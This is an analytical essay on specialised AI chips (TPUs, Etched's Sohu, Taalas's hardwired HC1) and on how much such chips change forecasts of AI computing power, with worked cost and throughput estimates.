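Manufacturing costs provide another comparison that doesn't rely on advertising. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood TPU costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and a B200 GPU about $6,400. Ironwood performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, and the B200 about 2.5 times as many. The manufacturing cost per H100-equivalent is therefore about $2,200 for Ironwood and $2,500 for the B200. This saving of about 14% is well within the error of the estimates and far smaller than the difference in what buyers pay.

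### Will GPUs keep their lead?

The first argument against GPUs is that most of the largest owners of AI chips can afford to design their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. All but Oracle design their own chips and buy enough to cover the development cost easily. Google also sells TPU capacity to Anthropic and has discussed a large deal with Meta, so a company can now stop using Nvidia's chips without designing its own. SemiAnalysis argues that customers gain from the TPU's lower lifetime cost "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia has to offer them better terms.

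Broadcom's sales show that the demand is real. Its revenue from AI chips reached $16.7 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier, according to TIKR. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that the company expects $21.7 billion in the next quarter. (These figures include networking chips, many of which work alongside GPUs.)

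Nvidia's defenders point to its other customers. I/O Fund reports that, according to Nvidia's managers, sales to governments, smaller cloud companies, start-ups and other businesses make up about half of the total and are growing by 100% a year. Few of these buyers could afford to design a chip, and many want hardware that will run whatever software they download. They could rent TPUs but would have to adapt their code.

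Researchers' habits also favour Nvidia. Air Street Press counts 15,327 mentions of the A100 in research papers, 9,823 of the H100 and H200 together, and 264 of Groq, the most cited start-up chip. A new method usually works on a GPU first because its inventor had one. However, academics publish far more papers than the big laboratories, so counts of mentions exaggerate Nvidia's lead in actual computing.

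The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether the largest companies or everyone else will buy more of the world's computing power. If the largest companies keep their share above 70%, Nvidia could lose its majority just because they build more of their own chips. But GPUs could keep their lead, even if a TPU costs less per token, if spending spreads to thousands of smaller buyers.

Neither outcome would require a more specialised chip than the ones now in use. GPUs and specialised chips are also becoming easier to combine. Amazon says that Trainium4, due in late 2026 or early 2027, will support Nvidia's fast links between chips, so customers can mix Trainium and GPUs in one cluster. GPUs made up about 70% of the computing power sold in both early 2024 and mid-2025, while the total sold per quarter grew about fourfold. The doubling of TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 is the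 strongest sign so far that this share is changing, but it came as Google switched to more powerful chips, and growth may be slower in the next few quarters.

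## Can a chip for one architecture or one model work?

Every chip in the last section runs software that engineers can rewrite when the model changes. Two start-ups set out to give up most of that flexibility. Etched planned a chip that could run only transformers, and Taalas makes one that can run only a single model. Both had working silicon by 2026, but by then Etched had changed its mind about how specialised its chip should be.

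### Etched's transformer chip

In 2024, Etched claimed that a server with eight of its Sohu chips would process over 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 70B, matching the throughput of 160 H100s. It also said that Sohu was an order of magnitude faster and cheaper than Nvidia's upcoming Blackwell GPUs. Etched didn't have a working chip at the time, so these were projections.

The test had 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers, and Etched didn't say whether its total included the prompts. It almost certainly did. If the 500,000 were all answer tokens, each Sohu chip would need about 75 times the peak speed of an H100. If prompts count, the claim breaks down as follows, at 140 billion operations per token:

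| Per chip, at 8 bits | H100 | Sohu, as claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 3,125 | 62,500 |
| Operations per second in use (trillions) | 440 | 8,750 |
| Share of peak speed in use | 22% | 90% |
| Peak operations per second (trillions) | 2,000 | 9,700 |

The twentyfold lead therefore combines a factor of about five from greater arithmetic capacity and about four from using a larger share of that capacity. Much of the second factor came from poor use of the H100s. A Blackwell GPU running at 75% of its peak, within SemiAnalysis's estimated range for GPUs running transformers, would do about 3,750 trillion operations a second. Sohu would be 2.3 times as fast, which is about the advantage expected for a specialised chip from the physics.

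Etched explained the extra arithmetic with a transistor count. A circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total takes about 10,000 transistors. An H100 has 528 tensor cores with 512 of these circuits each, which comes to 2.7 billion transistors, or 3.3% of the chip's 80 billion. Etched said most of a GPU's area supports programmability, so a chip for transformers alone could fit far more of these circuits.

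Wafer's *breaking down Etched's Sohu*, a self-described speculative analysis, accepts the 3.3% figure but not the conclusion drawn from it. Most of the other transistors are in caches, registers and connections to memory or other chips, which a transformer chip also needs. Wafer estimates that a designer could remove only 10–15% of the chip. Filling all of that space with multipliers would give the chip 4 to 5.5 times as many, but Wafer expects only two to three times as much arithmetic per unit of area.

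Power is a bigger obstacle than area. An H100 already draws up to 700 watts, and by Dally's figures nearly 80% of the energy in a matrix instruction goes into the arithmetic. Five times as many multipliers of the same kind, all running at full speed, would overheat the chip. Etched needed multipliers that used less energy, and the transistor count doesn't show how to build them.

Etched's patents contain a better argument for building a chip around transformers. Wafer describes a design with one large grid of multipliers for the weights and a separate circuit for attention, each with its own memory. Ordinary accelerators often have to pause the grid while a slower unit computes softmax. In one of Amazon's older cores, the grid is about 40 times as fast as that unit. Etched's design can multiply by the weights and compute attention at the same time.

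But the designer has to decide in advance how much of the chip to give to attention. In Llama 70B, attention accounts for about 4% of the arithmetic for a token that follows 2,000 others, and half of it after about 53,000. A chip balanced for short texts would leave its main grid idle on long ones. Long texts also use up the memory. Wafer calculates that an eight-chip Sohu server could serve 1,000 users with 2,048 tokens each. At 8,192 tokens each, the users' caches alone would need 1,280 gigabytes, more than the 1,152 gigabytes Wafer estimates the whole server has.

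### What Etched has shipped

Etched (2026) announced its first working chip in June 2026. It shipped the first rack in July to Jane Street, a trading firm, according to a later press release (2026). Jane Street says it tested the chip and is "pleased with the early results". According to TNW's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*, the firm had invested in Etched before becoming a customer. Infobae's *Etched evalúa ofertas que la valúan hasta en 50.000 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Etched co-founder Robert Wachen told TechCrunch the researchers Andrej Karpathy and Geoffrey Hinton had tried the hardware, but both are also investors.

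None of these announcements gives a speed in tokens per second. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) says that early customer tests show record throughput, latency and power efficiency, but it gives no numbers that an outsider could check. The company had over $1 billion in signed contracts by June, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show how much of the 2024 claim still holds.

Etched now describes a different machine from the one it announced. Its multipliers run at under half the voltage of most AI chips. Switching energy scales with the square of the voltage, so each operation should need less than a quarter of the usual energy. Circuits are slower at low voltage, so the designer uses spare area to add more of them. Etched says the chip can sustain over 80% of its peak speed without overheating. For decode, the machine combines HBM with fast on-chip memory that many chips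 share.

Neither idea depends on transformers, and Nvidia could lower the voltage of its GPUs too.

Etched has dropped the restriction to one architecture as well. In 2024 it wrote that if state-space models replaced transformers, its chips would be "useless". In June 2026 it said its systems were running Mamba, which is a state-space model, as well as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. StorageReview's *Etched Series C Lands $300M at $10.3B, the Highest-Valued Sequoia-Led Series C* reports that Etched wants customers to be able to keep the same hardware as architectures change. (Infobae still described Sohu as transformer-only in October, but the company's own statements are better evidence.)

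Part of the explanation may be that Mamba changed too. According to Wafer, Mamba's inventors rewrote the second version around matrix multiplication because the original ran poorly on tensor cores. Even so, a chip that runs both kinds of model is closer to a TPU than to the Sohu of 2024. The company with the most to gain from a transformer-only chip evidently decided it needed a more flexible one. This is evidence against architecture-specific chips, but not a direct test, because nobody has put the original design on sale.

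### How Taalas puts a model into silicon

Taalas, a Canadian start-up founded in 2023, took the opposite risk. Its HC1 chip is tied to Llama 3.1 8B.

Taalas's HC1 chip stores the model's weights in read-only memory, where the manufacturer fixes each bit by making or leaving out a connection. This memory sits beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from another chip and needs no HBM. It keeps some ordinary rewritable memory on the chip for data that changes during use, such as the KV cache.

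Patterns on the masks determine the chip's wiring. Taalas has said that it changes only two masks between models, so it can prepare most of the manufacturing before the weights exist. It says that turning a new model into a chip takes about two months.

Users can still adjust the length of text and add low-rank adapters. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter consists of two strips of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 weights compared with the grid's 16.8 million, so it takes up little memory. An adapter can change the model's style or teach it a narrow task, but it can't add layers or change the type of attention the model uses.

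### What the HC1 achieved

Taalas measured almost 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, which it says was about nine times the speed of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips at the time. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator with around 53 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

The speed is plausible, because it doesn't require much arithmetic. At 16 billion operations per token, 17,000 tokens a second takes 272 trillion operations a second, about a seventh of an H100's peak at 8 bits. The HC1 avoids the delay of reading weights from memory. A Blackwell GPU needs a millisecond to read this model at 8 bits, so it can't give one user more than 1,000 tokens a second. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor* puts Taalas 48 times ahead of Nvidia, which would mean the GPU produces about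 350 tokens a second. GPU software often falls that far short of the limit.

The HC1's advantage shrinks when the GPU serves many people. Suppose 300 users have 1,000 tokens of text each. A Blackwell GPU could read the weights and all their caches in about 3.5 milliseconds, so in theory it would generate about 87,000 tokens a second in total. If 17,000 is the HC1's total output as well as its speed for one user, the GPU matches the output of about five HC1s. Epoch AI estimates that the GPU costs about $6,400 to make, so an HC1 would have to cost less than about $1,250 to produce cheaper tokens. It may well cost that little, since it has no HBM and uses an older manufacturing process, but the gain would be much less than 48 times.

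Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a cost of about 0.75 cents per million tokens, about a thirteenth of the 10 cents that Cerebras charged for the same model. The real difference is probably smaller, because Cerebras's price presumably includes a profit, while the Taalas figure looks like an estimate of costs.

Taalas also had to compress the model. A commenter's summary of its website in sidnarsipur's forum thread *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)* lists 3-bit weights, which can take only eight values. Taalas said at the launch that it mixed 3-bit and 6-bit weights and that the result was somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU. There seems to be no independent measurement of how much worse. Nvidia's 4-bit experiments showed that the loss can be slight or ruinous, depending on how researchers scale the numbers. Taalas planned to use a 4-bit format in its next chip, which suggests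 it wasn't satisfied with 3-bit weights.

The forum summary also describes the HC1's cache as limited. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 66 kilobytes of attention data per token at 8 bits, so 100 megabytes of on-chip memory would hold the data for only about 1,500 tokens. That memory would use nearly 5 billion transistors, about 9% of the chip. Long documents and agents with long histories would need a different design or external memory.

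### Larger models, on paper

*Hardwired-Neuron Language Processing Units* (2025), by researchers in China, applies a related idea to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 117 billion weights. Nearly all of the weights have 4 bits, so each can take only 16 values, which lets the researchers avoid most of the multiplication.

For example, suppose the inputs are 5, 6, 7 and 8 and the weights are 2, 3, 2 and 3. A normal chip does four multiplications. But a chip can also add up the inputs that share a weight and multiply once per group:

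2 × (5 + 7) + 3 × (6 + 8) = 66

With thousands of inputs and 16 possible weights, the chip can add up the inputs that share a weight before multiplying, which leaves at most 16 multiplications. Its wires carry each input to the adder for its weight, so the wiring encodes the model's weights.

The researchers estimate that hardwiring gpt-oss-120b in the obvious way would cost at least $6 billion in masks, because the model fills many chips and each needs its own set. Their design puts the weights only in the upper layers of wiring, so 60 of the 70 masks are the same for every chip. In the first version of the paper, this cuts the mask cost by a factor of 112 and brings the total one-time engineering cost (NRE) to about $184 million at 5 nm.

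In simulation, the chip produced almost 250,000 tokens a second, 5,555 times the speed of an H100. That implies a very weak baseline of only 45 tokens a second for the H100. The model uses about 5 billion weights per token, and an H100 can read that many at 4 bits in under a millisecond, so even one user could in principle get over 1,000 tokens a second. The paper estimates a more modest gain in cost-effectiveness, 8.6 times better than H100s with new weights every year. The researchers never made the chip, so the gain also depends on their model of the wiring, heat and manufacturing faults.

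Taalas has also simulated a larger system running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Kaitchup reports that the simulation gave about 12,000 tokens a second per user at 7.6 cents per million tokens. The system would need many chips in a chain, and the delays between them are hard to predict without building it.

### How many chips would a frontier model need?

The HC1 holds 8 billion weights. At the same density:

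| Model | Weights (billions) | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (the larger model) | 1,600 | 200 |

The hardwired-neuron design covers 13,232 square millimetres, about the area of 15 HC1 chips at the 880 square millimetres given in the forum summary. The two designs use different processes and number formats, so their close agreement is partly luck, but it makes an estimate of roughly 200 chips for a frontier-scale model more credible. A newer process or a denser layout might halve that number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so those could need more or fewer chips.

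Three of Google's TPU 8i chips can hold DeepSeek-V4, which takes up about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. They would be far slower than the hardwired version, but an owner with few users could start with them instead of having to buy all 200 hardwired chips to answer a single question.

Mixture of experts makes this worse, because a model like V4 uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token. Unused weights in HBM cost little, since memory is cheap compared with arithmetic circuits. In a hardwired chip, the weights of an idle expert occupy silicon that can't do anything else. The owner could keep more experts busy by serving many users at once, but the popular experts would still limit the speed while others sat idle.

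Each of the 200 chips would also be different, because it holds a different part of the model. At 6 nm, a full set of masks would cost roughly $11 million on the doubling trend described earlier, so 200 sets would cost over $2 billion. Changing only two of the about 70 masks for each chip would reduce that to around $65 million per model. A large AI company could easily pay this, but it would still need spares of all 200 kinds, because only an identical chip can replace one that fails.

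### Would the model outlast the chip?

A model-specific chip is useful only while people want its model. OpenAI and Anthropic announce when they release and retire models, and the time between those dates is a rough measure of how long a model is wanted. The fourth column below allows two months to make the chips. The last column applies the payback formula from earlier, leaving out the design cost and assuming that a GPU would have stayed useful for 48 months.

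| Model | Released | Retired | Months left for the chip | Gain needed to match GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (in the API) | February 2025 | July 2025 | 2.5 | 19 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 10 | 4.8 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | June 2024 | October 2025 | 14 | 3.4 times |
| GPT-4o (in ChatGPT) | May 2024 | February 2026 | 19 | 2.5 times |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 20 | 2.4 times |

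Five models are a small sample, and GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive and OpenAI withdrew it early. Still, most of the required gains are smaller than I expected from the pace of releases, and a chip that made tokens ten times cheaper would pay for itself on four of the five.

Retirement dates overstate the chip's useful life, though, because demand for a model falls long before the company switches it off. Anthropic released a successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months. The two months are also Taalas's own estimate, and a buyer would need more time to install and test the chips. An AI company that made its own chips could save some of that time by sending the weights to the factory before the model's public release, but it could not then correct the base weights during final testing.

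Open models can stay in use longer, since each user decides when to stop using them. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, and Cerebras was still selling access to it in February 2026, when Taalas announced the HC1. A chip made two months after the model's release would have had 17 months of use by then. The HC1 arrived 19 months after the model, but Taalas had to develop the underlying design first and wouldn't need to repeat most of that work for later chips.

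### Where a hardwired model makes most sense

Speed for a single user is the clearest advantage. An agent writing 100,000 tokens needs over three minutes at 500 tokens a second and about six seconds at 17,000. Adding more GPUs doesn't remove that wait, because each token depends on the last.

Programmable chips are getting faster too. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens a second per user on GLM-5, a 744-billion-weight model, with software that keeps the whole decode process running as one program on a Blackwell server. The Taalas system for DeepSeek-R1 would be 24 times as fast, but its speed is simulated, while the GPU speed was measured. Groq's and Cerebras's chips reach high speeds in another way, and their owners can load a new model the day it comes out.

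A hardwired chip could also help a larger model by guessing its next words. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts each proposal with probability *a*, and the draft contains *k* tokens, then on average

tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* at 0.8 and *k* at 8, each pass yields about 4.3 tokens. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds and a GPU needs one millisecond per draft token, the total is 18 milliseconds, which gives about 240 tokens a second. A chip as fast as the HC1 would write the draft in half a millisecond and raise the speed to about 410 tokens a second, not counting any delay in passing tokens between the chips.

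This use avoids several of the HC1's weaknesses. The large model rejects bad guesses, so 3-bit weights reduce speed somewhat but don't make the answers worse. The draft model can also stay in use when the large model changes, as long as the new one divides text into the same tokens and the guesses remain good enough. An adapter could help maintain the quality of the guesses. But the gain here is 1.7 times, and the owner still has to run the large model on ordinary chips.

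Small devices are a more speculative market. A toy or a household appliance may do one job with one model for years, and its maker doesn't need to match the newest chatbot. *ROMA* (2025), another design that exists only on paper, stores an 8-billion-weight Llama model at 2 bits per weight in read-only memory, with ordinary memory for adapters and the cache. Its projected speed is over 20,000 tokens a second. However, at the HC1's density, a billion weights take up about 110 square millimetres, roughly as much as a phone's entire main processor, and most of that silicon would be worthless once a better model appeared.

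In August 2026, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced a deal to buy Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). In November, the Russian article *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reported that AMD had completed the purchase for up to $2.9 billion. Of that, $1.4 billion depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet.

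AMD plans to sell hardwired chips, which run particular models, alongside its Instinct GPUs. DonanımHaber reports that AMD expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can support new models. The company hasn't said which products will include hardwired weights or when they will go on sale.

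## How much do specialised chips change compute forecasts?

Suppose AMD's hardwired chips, or some other specialised design, succeed commercially. How much a forecaster should then raise a projection of the computing power available to AI depends as much on how fast computing power is already growing as on how good the chip is.

### What a thousandfold gain would have bought in 2018

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or increased about tenfold each year. Most of the growth came from researchers using, and being willing to pay for, more chips at once, though GPUs and TPUs also contributed by performing more operations per dollar. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, partly because many start-ups were developing AI chips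 and some claimed their chips would soon perform far more operations per watt.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that the trend would soon become unaffordable. He put the cost of the largest experiment so far at about $10 million, and the most that even the US government might spend on one at $200 billion. Costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so they would reach that limit in five or six years. If new hardware made computing 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the usual improvement, the trend could last only another three to four years. (Carey's conversion from growth in computing to growth in cost contains a small algebra slip. The corrected range is 3.2 to 3.8 years.)

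A thousandfold gain buys so little time because such a steep trend covers the same ground within a few years anyway. If computing power starts at *C* and grows *g*-fold a year, it reaches *C* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. A one-time gain of *k* raises that to *k* × *C* × *g*^*t*. The old trend reaches the same level *s* years later, when *g*^*s* = *k*, so

shift in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

| One-time gain (*k*) | Chip efficiency, 1.35 times a year | World stock of AI chips, 2.25 times a year | Frontier training runs, 5 times a year |
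|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.6 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 2 times | 2.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 10 times | 7.7 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |

The first two growth rates come from the *AI 2027* compute forecast. The third is the top of Epoch AI's range of four to five times a year for frontier language models. A tenfold gain equals almost eight years of ordinary progress in chips, but less than a year and a half of growth in training runs. Training runs grow faster because AI companies also keep buying more chips. The last column is the relevant one for forecasting when someone will train a model of a given size.

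OpenAI's tenfold trend didn't last. Dean estimates that OpenAI's largest training run of 2024 took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,900 times as many as AlphaGo Zero had used seven years earlier. Tenfold growth each year would have made it ten million times as many. AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time, so this comparison understates the usual growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the increase for the most notable models at 4.1 times a year since 2010. The start-ups' chips did little to keep the trend going. By Epoch AI's count, chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

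Carey assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. In the comments on *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post about Carey's reply, its author noted that these figures described general-purpose chips and guessed that AI chips would improve faster for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips improves by about 30% a year, or tenfold in just under nine years, which is well within Carey's range. AI chips have become much more specialised since 2018, but their cost-effectiveness has improved at a fairly ordinary rate.

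### Cotra's factor of six and Heim's orders of magnitude

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as Biological Anchors, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system with a transformative effect on the world. Its forecast of computing prices included an explicit allowance for specialisation. As *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises it, computing could become about 144 times cheaper over some 20 years:

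| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip design specific to deep learning, such as lower precision and better links between chips | 6 |
| Chipmakers spreading research costs over longer-lived designs | 2 |
| Buyers spreading the purchase price over more years of use | 2 |
| Economies of scale, further specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |

Cotra's forecast of a 144-fold improvement over 20 years equals 28% a year. Without the factor of six from design specific to deep learning, it would be 24-fold, or 17% a year. By the shift formula, that factor accounts for about seven of the 20 years of progress, so Cotra gave specialised design a substantial role but spread it over two decades. She considered the price forecast perhaps the least informed part of her model.

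Cotra's forecast has held up well so far. Its main assumption was that operations per dollar would double every two and a half years, or grow 32% a year, which is very close to Epoch AI's figure of 30%. Some of the design gain has also arrived on schedule. GPUs have gone from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic, and each step roughly doubled their peak speed. Together, the two steps made peak speed about four times higher, but only for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers, and most training can't yet count on the full gain.

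Cotra's forecast went wrong on algorithmic progress rather than chip design. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the forecast using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra came close on spending and on operations per dollar, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually became about three times as efficient a year. Over five years, that error compounds to a factor of about 65, compared with her factor of six over 20 years for chip design.

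A better chip also saves less time when algorithms improve faster. Crox's figures imply that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. At that rate, a given level of effective compute would arrive just under a year sooner with a tenfold gain from specialised chips, and three and a half months sooner with a twofold gain.

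Heim gave no date for his orders-of-magnitude gain, and he tied it to chips built for one system's architecture, which hardly anyone has tried to sell. The record since 2021 therefore doesn't refute him, but it shows no sign of such a jump. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that performance at 16 bits has grown steadily by 36% a year. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which predates Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, lists the two most efficient accelerators at 16 bits as Meta's MTIA, with up to 2.1 trillion operations a second per watt, and Nvidia's H100, with up to 1.4 trillion. MTIA's 1.5-fold lead equals about 14 months of progress at 40% a year, whereas one order of magnitude would equal almost seven years.

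### The inference chips in *AI 2027*

Of these forecasts, Dean's for *AI 2027* is the most explicit about specialised chips. Each year, he expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient for a given area of silicon and factories to produce 1.65 times as much area. Together, these would multiply the world's stock of AI chips by about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

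On that trend, the average AI chip made in 2027 would be about 2.2 times as powerful as an H100 of the same size. Dean raises this to 2.4, mostly because he expects AI companies to use their own models to design inference chips. The increase is only 9%, the same as if 9% of the silicon had gone into chips twice as efficient as the rest. This adds five million H100-equivalents to the year's production, so the stock reaches 100 million instead of 95 million. By the shift formula, specialised chips bring the forecast forward by about three weeks.

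Uncertainty about ordinary chip production is already larger than that. Dean expected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 8.5 million a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then and the stock had tripled during the year. The two counts use slightly different definitions, but Epoch AI's latest trend also shows the computing power sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

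Later in the forecast, Dean estimates how many copies of an AI researcher one company could run, and how fast. Because decode spends most of its time waiting for memory, he measures chips by their bandwidth, counting 3.6 terabytes a second as one H100. On this measure, specialised chips look far more important:

| Chip | Bandwidth, in H100s | Memory | Cost | Cost per H100 of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
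| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 90 gigabytes | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Nvidia R200 Ultra, a GPU expected in 2027 | 5.3 | 768 gigabytes | $100,000 | $19,000 |
| In-house inference chip expected in 2027 | 200 | 17.8 terabytes | $600,000 | $3,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 5,800 | 44 gigabytes | $2–3 million | $350–520 |

The in-house chip is hypothetical. It uses as much silicon as 60 H100s, with memory stacked directly on top. Dean's example is a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up five terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. After some memory is set aside, 11 terabytes are left for KV caches. Each copy of the model needs 25 gigabytes for its cache, so one chip can run 440 copies at once, each producing 45 tokens a second. A company that wants each copy to run faster could instead spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second.

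(Dean's memory figures don't agree with each other. A footnote gives the chip 360 memory stacks of 24 gigabytes each, which makes 8.6 terabytes instead of 17.8. With that much memory, about 74 copies would fit.)

The in-house chip offers over six times as much bandwidth per dollar as the GPU. But Dean prices the GPU with Nvidia's profit included and the in-house chip at close to its manufacturing cost, so part of the advantage comes from excluding Nvidia's margin. The company in his scenario uses only about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. A large gain on this work would speed up the automated research, which matters greatly to the scenario's plot, but would add little to the company's total computing power.

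Dean was right about the direction of chip design. OpenAI's Jalapeño has about 1.7 times the H100's 8-bit arithmetic performance and 4.3 times its bandwidth, so its ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic is 2.5 times the H100's. The ratio for Dean's imagined chip was twice the H100's. But Jalapeño is fairly conventional in size, and Dean's 60-H100 chip has not been built.

### A jump or a faster trend?

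The shift formula only works for a one-time gain, because the effect of a lasting change in the growth rate keeps compounding. If chips began to improve by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 1.35, then after *t* years they would be ahead of the old trend by a factor of (1.5 ÷ 1.35)^*t*. That factor is only 1.7 after five years and 2.9 after ten, and it would take 22 years to reach ten.

Bitcoin's experience suggests that specialisation brings a one-time jump, since mining chips improved mainly through better manufacturing after the switch to ASICs. A permanently faster trend would need new design gains every year. AI systems that design chips could in principle provide them, but even Dean, whose scenario has AI research accelerating dramatically in 2027, gives these systems only a marginal effect on chip efficiency that year.

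A forecaster looking only at the data could easily mistake a one-time gain from specialised chips for a lasting increase in growth. Companies don't replace all their chips at once, so a threefold gain that spread through the market over four years would look like an extra 32% of growth each year. If the forecaster extended that rate to ten years, they would predict a 16-fold gain instead of a threefold one.

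The underlying growth rate can fall as well, which makes a one-time gain equivalent to more years of growth. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a tenfold gain equals 1.7 years of growth. But the largest AI companies have grown partly by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow hardly any faster than the world's total, and a tenfold gain would equal 2.1 years of growth.

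Spending may also stop growing. Epoch AI expects spending on AI data centres and chips to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. It calculates that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share, sustaining fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year. If spending stayed flat, the computing power companies buy each year would grow only as fast as chips become more cost-effective, about 30% a year. A tenfold gain from specialised chips would then equal almost nine years of growth. Specialised chips therefore matter most to forecasters who expect AI spending to level off.

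### Specialisation that the trend already includes

Adding a gain from specialised chips to a historical trend can count the same gain twice. Rahman attributes the 36% yearly growth in 16-bit performance partly to better manufacturing and partly to "specialized design for AI workloads". Smaller number formats and tensor cores brought improvements beyond that trend.

The gain a forecaster can still add therefore depends on which trend the forecast extends. Growth in 16-bit speed leaves out the gain from smaller number formats, so a forecaster can reasonably add some of that gain for work that can use those formats. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare chips by their fastest 8-bit speed, so they already include the gain from 8-bit arithmetic but not from the later move to 4 bits.

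Dally's account of Nvidia's progress shows how large the double counting could be. Speed per chip rose a thousandfold from 2012 to 2022, which is a doubling every year. Smaller number formats and more complex instructions contributed a factor of 200, or 1.7 times a year, while he estimates that manufacturing contributed only 1.1 times a year. Someone who extended this doubling beyond 2022 and then added a tenfold gain for "AI ASICs" would count the gains from matrix units and low precision twice, because the trend already includes them.

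The opposite mistake is to assume that the historical trend would continue without further specialisation. By Dean's breakdown, his growth rate of 1.35 times a year already includes some specialisation. Between the H100 and Nvidia's Rubin GPU, he attributes a factor of 1.7 to better manufacturing and about 1.4 to other improvements, such as better design. Over three years, that factor of 1.4 amounts to 11% a year.

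Suppose Nvidia's engineers run out of such improvements, and a new kind of specialised chip then delivers a threefold gain. At 11% a year, that gain would replace the missing improvements for about ten years. The original forecast would therefore be correct, and adding the threefold gain to it would make it three times too high. It may well be right to treat gains of two or three times, the most plausible ones for training, as already included in the forecast.

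### How inference chips could speed up training

The largest plausible gains from specialised chips are in decode, while the forecasts that worry people most are about training. But cheaper decode also helps to train models, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data, then train a new model on the best of it.

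If a fraction *f* of the work of making a model is inference, and chips do that part *k* times as efficiently, then

overall gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

Dean gives what he calls a best guess of how a leading AI company divides its computing power. The table below adds to his figures the assumption that half of post-training computing power goes to writing answers. Post-training is the training after a model has learned from its main body of text.

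| | 2024 | Late 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, as a share of all computing | 40% | 20% |
| Post-training, as a share of training runs | 40% | 95% |
| Synthetic data, as a share of all computing | 20% | 22% |
| Inference, as a share of training runs and synthetic data combined | 47% | 75% |
| Overall gain if inference is 3 times as efficient | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Overall gain if inference is 10 times as efficient | 1.7 times | 3.1 times |

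At 4.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold gain across all of training would equal 18 months of growth. If the gain applied only to the inference done during training, it would equal about four months with the 2024 division of work and nine months with the 2027 one. Heim's question therefore matters more now that AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but even a very good inference chip would improve training as a whole much less than it improves inference.

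Tenfold is probably also too high for this work. A training system can generate thousands of answers at once, and such large batches remove much of a specialised chip's advantage. Chips with built-in weights can't do reinforcement learning in the usual way, because the weights change with each round of training. They could still generate synthetic data using a model that has finished training.

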